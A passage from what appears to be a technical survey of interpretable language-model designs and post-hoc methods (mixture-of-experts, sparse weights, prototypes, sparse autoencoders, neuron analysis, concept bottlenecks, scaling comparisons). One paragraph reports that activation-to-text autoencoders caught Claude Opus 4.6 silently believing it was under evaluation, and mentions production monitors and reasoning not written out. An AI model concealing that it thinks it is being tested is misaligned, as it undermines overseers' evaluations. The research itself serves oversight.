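A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward network with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Developers usually do this to save computation. With few experts, each has to cover unrelated subjects. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) therefore gave every layer 262,144 experts, hoping each would specialise in one thing.

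Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory. By their estimate, an earlier design with a million experts would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer. Monet instead assembles its experts from halves. In the simpler of its two versions, leaving out bias terms, expert $(i,j)$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_i x)$$

where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. A layer stores 512 first halves $U_i$ and 512 second halves $V_j$, which combine into 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. The router scores the two sets of halves separately, and an expert's weight is the product of its two scores. The experts are therefore less independent than their number suggests. Each shares its first half with 511 others and its second half with another 511, so training cannot adjust one expert without changing its relatives.

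The loss in accuracy is small. The better version of Monet, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary transformer with 3.8 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text.

Some experts do look specialised. One responds to chemical formulas and another to US states. One responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian", and another, which Park and colleagues label "Bay Areas", responds to "Bay" in place names. However, seven of the ten examples they give for the "Bay Areas" expert are the word "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority".

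Their deletion tests are stronger evidence than the word lists. In a Monet trained on code, they removed the experts the router used mainly for Python. The share of Python problems the model could solve within 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points, while the average for five other languages fell by 1.1 points.

Some specialisation may arise without being designed in. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined ordinary mixture-of-experts models and found that a single neuron inside an expert is often enough to detect a concept, whereas dense models, which use all their weights for every token, tend to spread a concept over many neurons. Park and colleagues found no expert in OLMoE, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, that met their criterion for specialising in an academic subject. These findings are compatible, because an expert made of specialised neurons can still cover many subjects.

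### Sparse weights

Knowing which expert is active does not explain what it computes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make individual connections readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

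When most weights are zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the hidden state, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them. Sparsity also weakens the rotation argument of Elhage and colleagues, because rotating the space would make most of the zero weights non-zero.

To measure the effect, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons and other small components that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same prediction loss. Removing only these components severely harmed performance.

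One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 components and 9 connections and works in two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The output head turns this signal into the matching closing mark.

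A bottleneck before the output head could at most have included a variable for "close with a double quotation mark". The circuit also shows where this information came from and how it reached the end of the string.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, a list with two opening brackets in its first ten tokens has an average of 0.2, and the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly predict one. Gao and colleagues tested the complete model, and it did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is much better evidence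 for an explanation than fitting examples already seen.

These results come from three circuits that were picked by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several components. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have an understandable function on their own, far more than in dense models.

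Sparse-weight models need by far the most computation of any design in this section, 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect them never to reach the frontier, and have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

They therefore also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' hidden states. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on predicting colons.

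### Prototypes tied to training text

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, whose authors include Adebayo of Guide Labs, use training examples to give the parts meaning. Their model, PRISM, compares the final hidden state $z$ with a bank of learned vectors called prototypes. It keeps the $k$ most similar and splits the logits as follows:

$$\ell=\sum_{i}a_i\,(Wp_i)+Wr,\qquad r=z-\sum_i a_ip_i$$

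Here $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ is its cosine similarity to $z$ (never below zero), $W$ is the output head and $r$ is the residual. The largest model has 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes, of which at most 32 are active at a time.

As in Steerling, the sum would be exact with any prototypes. Two clustering losses connect the prototypes to real text. One pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the current batch of training text, and the other pulls each hidden state towards its most similar prototype. A user can then look up the training passages closest to an active prototype. For example, one prototype favours "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership", and its nearest passages end in phrases such as "cultivates in each student a sense of".

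In a model with 124 million parameters trained on children's stories, the clustering losses raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest real hidden state from 0.18 to 0.99. The prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. When Ley and colleagues removed each part of the sum in turn, the loss rose by 8.1 without the prototypes and by 0.64 without the residual. The model therefore depends mostly on the prototypes, but removing the residual still nearly doubles the perplexity.

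They also added prototypes to an already trained model, which gives a rare direct comparison of built-in and post-hoc structure. The similarity reached at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 when they trained the prototypes from the start. But they left the transformer's own layers unchanged, so retraining the whole model might have narrowed the gap.

How much accuracy PRISM loses depends on its training data. When trained on educational web pages, the 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM averaged 48.95% on seven benchmarks, and an ordinary transformer averaged 48.89%. When trained on a broader mix that included code and scientific text, PRISM scored 47.3% and the ordinary model 49.7%. PRISM matched the ordinary model only after training on five times as much text.

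Prototypes also reduce the computation needed to estimate which training passages influenced an output. Each position in the training text activates only a few prototypes, so a program can store a short record of them instead of running the model again. On the small model, this was 470 times faster than a standard method, and the two methods' rankings overlapped substantially. Ley and colleagues have not yet checked the rankings by retraining without the top passages.

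PRISM's prototypes sit at the output, so they do not reveal the steps inside the model. For future work, Ley and colleagues suggest putting prototypes in earlier layers.

### Finding names afterwards

In all of these designs, someone has to work out what the parts mean after training. Tamkin and colleagues read examples, and Ley and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write labels. Park and colleagues had a chat version of Monet describe its own experts. For an expert that responds to the word "cartilage", it produced descriptions such as a thin, protective membrane around organs. The labels play no role in training, so training does not correct bad ones.

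A model may also have no part for the concept someone wants to control. Tamkin and colleagues found 18 codes for football, spread over several attention heads. Ley and colleagues looked for prototypes for sexual content by searching for ones that favour sexual words, which flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes. Subtracting five times their contribution to the logits lowered the average rating for such content from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, with no loss of text quality according to the same language model judge. The search works because sexual content has a recognisable vocabulary. It would probably be much less useful for a concept like deception, which can use any words.

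Tack and colleagues (2025) take concepts from a sparse autoencoder and feed them into the pretraining of a language model. Shani groups this with methods that train a model on continuous concepts as well as on tokens. Gao, Meng and colleagues count it, like CB-LLMs, as a hybrid with side channels. The features exist before pretraining starts, so researchers could name them in advance, but only by inspecting features that another network learned without labels.

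## The case for decomposing ordinary models after training

Someone has to name the codes, experts and prototypes after training anyway, so a developer could train an ordinary model and look for readable parts in it. This doesn't affect the model's abilities, because the analysis uses recorded activity and changes no weights. It also works on the models people use. Steerling has 8 billion parameters, whereas researchers have applied post-hoc methods to commercial Claude models and to open models with up to trillions of parameters. These methods can examine every layer, not only the last. They also need no list of concepts, so they can find concepts that nobody thought to include.

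### Superposition

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that neurons, the individual units inside a feed-forward network, are the obvious but wrong parts of a model to read, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

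Superposition is a hypothesis about why this happens. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A model could therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, with some overlap between concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that Anthropic trained to store 400 features with 30 neurons.

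The overlap does little harm as long as most concepts are absent from most texts. When two concepts do occur together, their sum can resemble a third. In the article's example of five concepts packed into two neurons, "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions. Researchers run the finished model on a large amount of text and record its hidden states at one layer. They then train a second network to rewrite each hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few learned vectors. The first half of this network, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature $i$:

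$$f_i=\max(0,\ e_i\cdot h+b_i)$$

where the vector $e_i$ and the number $b_i$ are learned. The second half is a dictionary with one vector $d_i$ of length one for each feature. Multiplying these vectors by their activations and adding them up gives the reconstruction $\hat h=\sum_i f_i d_i$ (most versions also add a constant vector). Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

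The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a sparsity penalty proportional to total activation, which encourages the network to use only a few features at a time. The dictionary vectors have a fixed length because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by using tiny activations and very long vectors. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

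Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "music" (1, 0), "money" (−0.6, 0.8) and "weather" (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three vectors, and every $b_i$ is zero. One text is only about music, with a strength of 2. Another is about the record business, so its hidden state is twice the music vector plus the money vector.

| | Music only | Record business |
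|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (2, 0) | (1.4, 0.8) |
| "Music" activation | 2 | 1.4 |
| "Money" activation | 0 (from −1.2) | 0 (from −0.2) |
| "Weather" activation | 0 (from −1.2) | 0 (from −1.48) |
| Reconstruction | (2, 0) | (1.4, 0) |
| Error left over | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) |

The autoencoder reconstructs the first text perfectly. In the second, it underestimates music and does not detect money at all, because the two vectors point partly in opposite directions. A different encoder vector for "money", such as (−0.3, 1), would detect it here, but with an activation of only 0.38 instead of the correct 1.

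The sparsity penalty adds a smaller error. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the loss for the first text is lowest when the music activation is 1.95, slightly below the correct value of 2. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a larger error.

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

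### Naming the features

A feature is at first identified only by a number. To name it, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly and, as with a Backpack's sense vectors, checks which tokens' scores its dictionary vector raises most. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, shows both the passages and the tokens. One of the 24,576 features it lists for a layer of GPT-2 small raises the scores of "liness" and "clean", so "cleanliness" is a plausible name. The tokens whose scores it lowers most, such as "yip" and "sson", don't suggest a name.

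With this many features, researchers use language models to name most of them. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, for example, describes an automated pipeline for labelling the features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A second model can then test a label by using it to predict where the feature will be active.

Feature names based on the examples that activate the feature most strongly are often too narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" but that could also activate on anything vaguely awe-inspiring, and sometimes on text with no visible connection.

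### What features have shown in large models

In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude Sonnet. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a LessWrong discussion of the results, notes that many of them respond to the same concept in different languages and in images, and that related concepts have similar vectors. The vector for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, is close to the vectors for other things in San Francisco.

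Researchers then began tracing how features affect one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, approximated the feed-forward networks of Claude 3.5 Haiku with sparse features and followed the connections between them. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for "Texas" became active and then contributed to the answer, "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers did not have to specify "Texas" as a concept in advance, and the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

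Astral Codex Ten's 2026 overview reports that different teams got different features from the same model, and that applications such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods.

### How readable neurons already are

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. He had co-written the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and he now thinks he misread it. The neuron detects a V shape, which pointed faces and car fronts share, along with the corners of pool tables. (According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he later clarified that it does still detect cats and cars.)

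Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 are better evidence than one reinterpreted neuron. In the original model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a version with the same size and training data, but with architectural improvements intended to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small models' neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general where a larger model had neurons for particular kinds. This is evidence against the idea that models mix unrelated concepts for lack of space, because the small models should then have mixed them most.

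A neuron in a language model adds a fixed vector $w$ to the hidden state, multiplied by its activation $a$, which can be positive or negative. Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them poles. Each pole is a fixed vector with a non-negative weight that depends on context, like a sense vector in a Backpack, but later layers process the result, so its effect on the logits can vary from text to text.

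Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. He does not yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 from the same model. Much of the increase therefore comes from better tools and looser criteria rather than newer models.

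Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which he regards as a single concept that grew offshoots. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers this definition too loose. The neuron's history explains why its meanings ended up together, but a person who sees it activate still has to work out which one applies.

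At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, measured what neurons contribute without having to count their meanings. They used the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a linear map for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

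Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron that doesn't do this can still contribute one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

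### How many neurons a reader would need

Readable neurons are of limited use if every prediction depends on all of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model wrote a singular or plural verb.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters on ordinary text. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

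They also had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons. A judge model given only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text is seldom related to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that perfect predictions would have repaired.

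inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left out one expert that is always active. Including it raises the share of neurons that their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

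These findings weaken the case for sparse autoencoders, and for codebooks and sparse weights, which are meant to supply the small readable parts that ordinary models supposedly lack. They challenge named concepts less. Steerling splits a prediction into at most 160 concept contributions and a residual, although this covers only the last step of the computation. A person can hope to read that many contributions, but nobody can read 286,000 neurons per token, however clear each one is. Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that neurons with individually harmless meanings could do something dangerous in combination.

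### From complete explanation to translation

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain models completely, by decomposing them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and partial answers are needed more urgently. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more tasks than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems. The team also has to investigate real incidents, and to do so it often needs to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) had described a similar change of direction by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

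Anthropic has had more success translating internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary sentences. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to describe a hidden state in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the hidden state from the description alone. They train both copies with reinforcement learning to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The description acts as a bottleneck that can express concepts in any words instead of drawing on a fixed list, but the original model's predictions never pass through it.

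In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Someone listing concepts in advance might easily have left out the concept of being evaluated.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true statements, so a fluent description can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main cases with other methods. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

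### Does the model compute with these parts?

Gao and colleagues object that a sparse autoencoder only approximates the model's hidden states, so an explanation in terms of its features describes a slightly different computation from the model's own. Shani writes that post-hoc methods offer the weakest guarantee that what they find is really in the model, since autoencoders trained from different starting points find partly different features.

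The explanation can include its error as a residual, as Steerling does, which makes the sum exact again. This resolves the complaint about accuracy but not the one about meaning, and the error may contain something important.

Experiments are a better answer. The swap from Texas to California changed the model's answer as the explanation predicted. In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether editing it will change behaviour, which helps researchers pick out the features that matter. Such experiments show that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the direction is a single unit for the model, since a blend of two real features would also have an effect.

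Neurons avoid most of the objection because they are already part of the computation. They therefore meet the nativeness condition of Madsen and colleagues and leave no reconstruction error. Descriptions of neurons can be wrong, as can the names of built-in concepts. Training on labels does not guarantee that those names stay accurate, since Steerling's named and unnamed concepts became entangled again during fine-tuning.

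## What does the built-in structure cost in performance?

Post-hoc methods do not change a model's weights, so they do not reduce its performance. Built-in structure does change the model, and measuring any loss in performance requires a second model trained on the same text with the same amount of computation, but without the structure. Few published comparisons match both the text and the computation. How strictly a design enforces its structure also matters, because a model that can make predictions without using the concepts may keep its accuracy by doing so.

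### Backpacks

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of three sizes. For each size, they also trained an ordinary transformer with the same specification as the network that computes the Backpack's weights. They trained all six models on 52 billion tokens, about five passes through the OpenWebText dataset.

In the LAMBADA test, a model has to predict the last word of a passage, which usually depends on something much earlier in the text. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

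| Model | Parameters | OpenWebText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Wikitext perplexity | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack Micro | 40M | 31.5 | 110 | 24.7% | 71.5 | 75.6% |
| Transformer Micro | 30M | 34.4 | 201 | 21.3% | 79.5 | 77.8% |
| Backpack Mini | 100M | 23.5 | 42.7 | 31.6% | 49.0 | 76.2% |
| Transformer Mini | 70M | 24.5 | 58.8 | 29.7% | 52.8 | 80.4% |
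| Backpack Small | 170M | 20.1 | 26.5 | 37.5% | 40.9 | 76.3% |
| Transformer Small | 124M | 20.2 | 32.7 | 34.9% | 42.2 | 81.9% |

At the largest size, the Backpack and the transformer predict web text equally well. The Backpack is better on LAMBADA and Wikitext but clearly worse on grammar, which Hewitt and colleagues find curious and do not explain. One possible reason is that a Backpack can only express agreement between words by reweighting fixed vectors, whereas a transformer can compute a new vector for each context.

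This comparison does not adjust for the parameters and computation that the sense vectors add. The largest Backpack has 37% more parameters than the transformer it is compared with, and one pass through it takes about 1.4 times as long, though looking up precomputed sense vectors after training saves some of that time. A fairer comparison would use a transformer with 170 million parameters, whose perplexity can be roughly estimated from the smaller transformers. Between 70 and 124 million parameters, perplexity fell from 24.5 to 20.2. If it kept falling at that rate (a straight line on logarithmic axes), a transformer with 170 million parameters would reach about 18.2, compared with the Backpack's 20.1. The same method gives a transformer 21.7 against the Backpack's 23.5 at the middle size, and 30.7 against 31.5 at the smallest. By this estimate, the Backpack's perplexity would be higher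 than that of an equally large transformer by about 3% at the smallest size, 8% at the middle size and 10% at the largest.

The raw figures move in the same direction. As the models grow, the Backpack's lead in perplexity over its smaller partner shrinks from 8% to 4% to almost nothing, while its deficit on BLiMP grows from 2.2 to 5.6 points. The trend is not encouraging, but three sizes are thin evidence for it, especially as Hewitt and colleagues trained the largest pair only once. They call it fundamentally uncertain whether Backpacks would remain a viable alternative at larger scales.

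They also tested how many senses a word needs by training four models of about the Mini size for half as long, each with a weighting network of 72.7 million parameters.

| Senses per word | Total parameters | OpenWebText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3M | 38.5 |
| 4 | 75.6M | 29.3 |
| 16 | 80.5M | 26.0 |
| 64 | 100.2M | 24.0 |

Going from one sense to four adds less than 2% to the parameters and lowers perplexity by 24%, so this gain comes from the senses rather than the model's size. Going from 16 to 64 senses adds 24% to the parameters and lowers perplexity by 8%, roughly what an ordinary transformer would gain by growing that much. This increase also quadruples the number of vectors a person has to read.

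### Classifiers and generators with named concepts

Sun and colleagues compared their concept bottleneck classifiers with ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained models on the same datasets. One of the datasets, SST2, consists of film reviews. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, bottleneck | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
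| RoBERTa, bottleneck without concept correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| GPT-2, bottleneck | 90.7 | 97.3 | 92.6 | 99.2 |
| GPT-2, ordinary | 91.5 | 97.6 | 94.5 | 99.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, bottleneck | 96.2 | 98.6 | 94.6 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 96.1 | 96.3 | 95.4 | 99.3 |

Sun and colleagues put the gap at under 1%, which is right for most of these pairs. The largest shortfall is 1.9 points, for GPT-2 on AG News, the only dataset where the bottleneck does worse with all three pretrained models. The largest gain, 2.3 points for Gemma on Yelp, is probably due to poor fine-tuning of the ordinary Gemma model rather than the bottleneck, because that model scores below both RoBERTa and GPT-2 there despite being many times larger.

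Automatic concept correction makes these results harder to interpret because it also trains the concept layer to predict the class. Without the correction, the RoBERTa bottleneck scores 4.5 to 5.0 points lower than the ordinary model on three datasets and 0.9 points lower on DBpedia. Part of that loss comes from noisy labels, so a bottleneck whose variables represent only the concepts they are named after would probably lose between zero and these amounts.

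To test generation, Sun and colleagues had each model write text and then measured the perplexity of that text under a separate copy of Llama 3.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, bottleneck | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, bottleneck without adversary | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, bottleneck | 78.9 | 17.1 | 30.6 | 45.7 |
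| Llama 2 13B, ordinary | 31.3 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| Mistral 7B, bottleneck | 55.3 | 14.8 | 23.2 | 14.9 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 32.7 | 8.9 | 21.8 | 25.2 |

Sun and colleagues call the quality similar because text that isn't fluent has a perplexity of around 500. But the full bottleneck model does worse than the ordinary one in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and its perplexity is about 38% higher on average (geometric mean). The adversary that removes concepts from the side channel accounts for little of this gap, except perhaps on SST2. On Yelp, the Llama 3 version has almost twice the ordinary model's perplexity with or without the adversary.

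This measure is a poor guide to the cost because a model that repeats stock phrases gets a lower perplexity than one that writes varied and unusual sentences. The standard test, which they did not use here, is the model's own perplexity on reviews and articles that it has not trained on. That would directly measure how much predictive ability the conversion removes.

### Protein models

Ismail and colleagues report their models' perplexity on 10,000 antibodies from a public dataset. Random guessing among the 33 tokens would give a perplexity of 33.

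| Model | Receives concept values as input | 24M | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBSTER | No | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| ESM2 | No | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| C-pLM | Yes | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| CC-pLM | Yes | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |
| CB-pLM (concept bottleneck) | No | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |

The bottleneck model beats ESM2, a widely used protein model, at all three sizes they share. But ESM2 was trained separately, so the comparison also reflects differences in data and training procedure. LBSTER, another model without a concept layer, is far worse than the bottleneck model at 24 million parameters and slightly better at 150 million. This inconsistency suggests that the training procedure affects these results more than the concept layer does.

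C-pLM and CC-pLM are closer matches to the bottleneck model, because Ismail and colleagues trained all three on the same sequences and concepts. At 150 million parameters, the bottleneck model's perplexity is 22% higher than C-pLM's and 17% higher than CC-pLM's. However, C-pLM and CC-pLM both receive true concept values along with the masked protein. Many of these values follow from the sequence itself, so they probably reveal something about the hidden amino acids. This puts the bottleneck model at a disadvantage of unknown size. The comparison also stops at 150 million parameters, and the bottleneck model does not improve between 650 million and 3 billion, whereas ESM2 does. The right baseline would have been an ordinary model trained on the same sequences without concept values as input.

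### Steerling's scaling study

Madsen and colleagues trained small transformers that predict the next token and small diffusion models of Steerling's type, each with and without the concept module. All four families of model used the same data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule.

For each family they chose four levels of computation, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). At each level they trained four to six model sizes, giving the smaller models more tokens so that the total computation stayed within 15% of the target. A model that is too small or too large for its budget has a higher loss, so the losses at each level form a U-shape. The bottom of a fitted parabola gives the best size $P^*$ and the lowest loss $L^*$ for a budget $C$. They then fitted two power laws to the four levels:

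$$P^*\propto C^{\alpha_P},\qquad L^*\propto C^{\alpha_L}$$

A separate fit to all the runs estimates the loss floor $L_\infty$, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets where available.

| Family | Range of $C$ in FLOPs | $\alpha_P$ | $\alpha_L$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
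| Next-token with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.686 | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 13% with an $\alpha_L$ of −0.060 and by 15% with −0.070. Taken literally, these results mean that the concept module makes models improve faster and lets them reach a lower loss than ordinary models ever could.

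Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to the fixed concept list. Every concept model, whatever its size, has as many concepts as Steerling. The smallest has 9 million parameters in its transformer and 74 million in its concept module, which is 89% of the total. By the paper's formula, the module accounts for about two thirds of the computation per token in that model but only about 3% in Steerling. The module therefore handicaps small models much more than large ones, which steepens the curve.

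The fits combine two effects that could move in opposite directions as models grow. The module's share of the computation has to shrink if the concept list stays fixed, but forcing hidden states to fit the concepts might hurt performance more. A difference in exponents makes the gap between two losses change with every increase in computation, so the penalty isn't fixed, although Madsen and colleagues summarise their results as a small, fixed offset in the exponents rather than a growing penalty. Here the gap changes in favour of the concept models, which is decent evidence against a penalty that grows quickly at this scale. It doesn't rule out a slowly growing penalty hidden by the shrinking overhead.

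The compute levels span a factor of 17 for the ordinary models and 31 for the concept models, which is narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, about 250 times the largest level for concept models and 760 times the largest for ordinary ones.

Madsen and colleagues used the small concept models to predict Steerling's loss. The fit with a floor gave 2.61 and a plain power law gave 2.25, while the actual value was 2.72. The better prediction was off by 0.11 nats, so Steerling's perplexity is about 12% higher than expected. This is a fairly good forecast over such a distance, but it concerns how predictably concept models scale and not how they compare with ordinary ones. (Absolute losses of diffusion models also depend on how one estimates them. For the ordinary diffusion family, four estimation methods gave floors from 1.9 to 3.4.)

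With the current list of concepts, the module would account for less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters. However, Madsen and colleagues hope to expand to millions of concepts, and the module stores two full-length vectors for each named concept. At Steerling's width, a million named concepts would add about 8 billion parameters and double the size of the model.

### Steerling against other open models

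At full size, Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling's base model with six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Average | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Math | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 52.3 | 44.4 | 8.0 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
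| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 53.2 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 81.2 | 72.3 | 81.2 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 45.9 | 70.3 | 31.4 | 70.5 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 53.1 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 80.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 79.8 | 67.5 | 19.1 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 80.1 |

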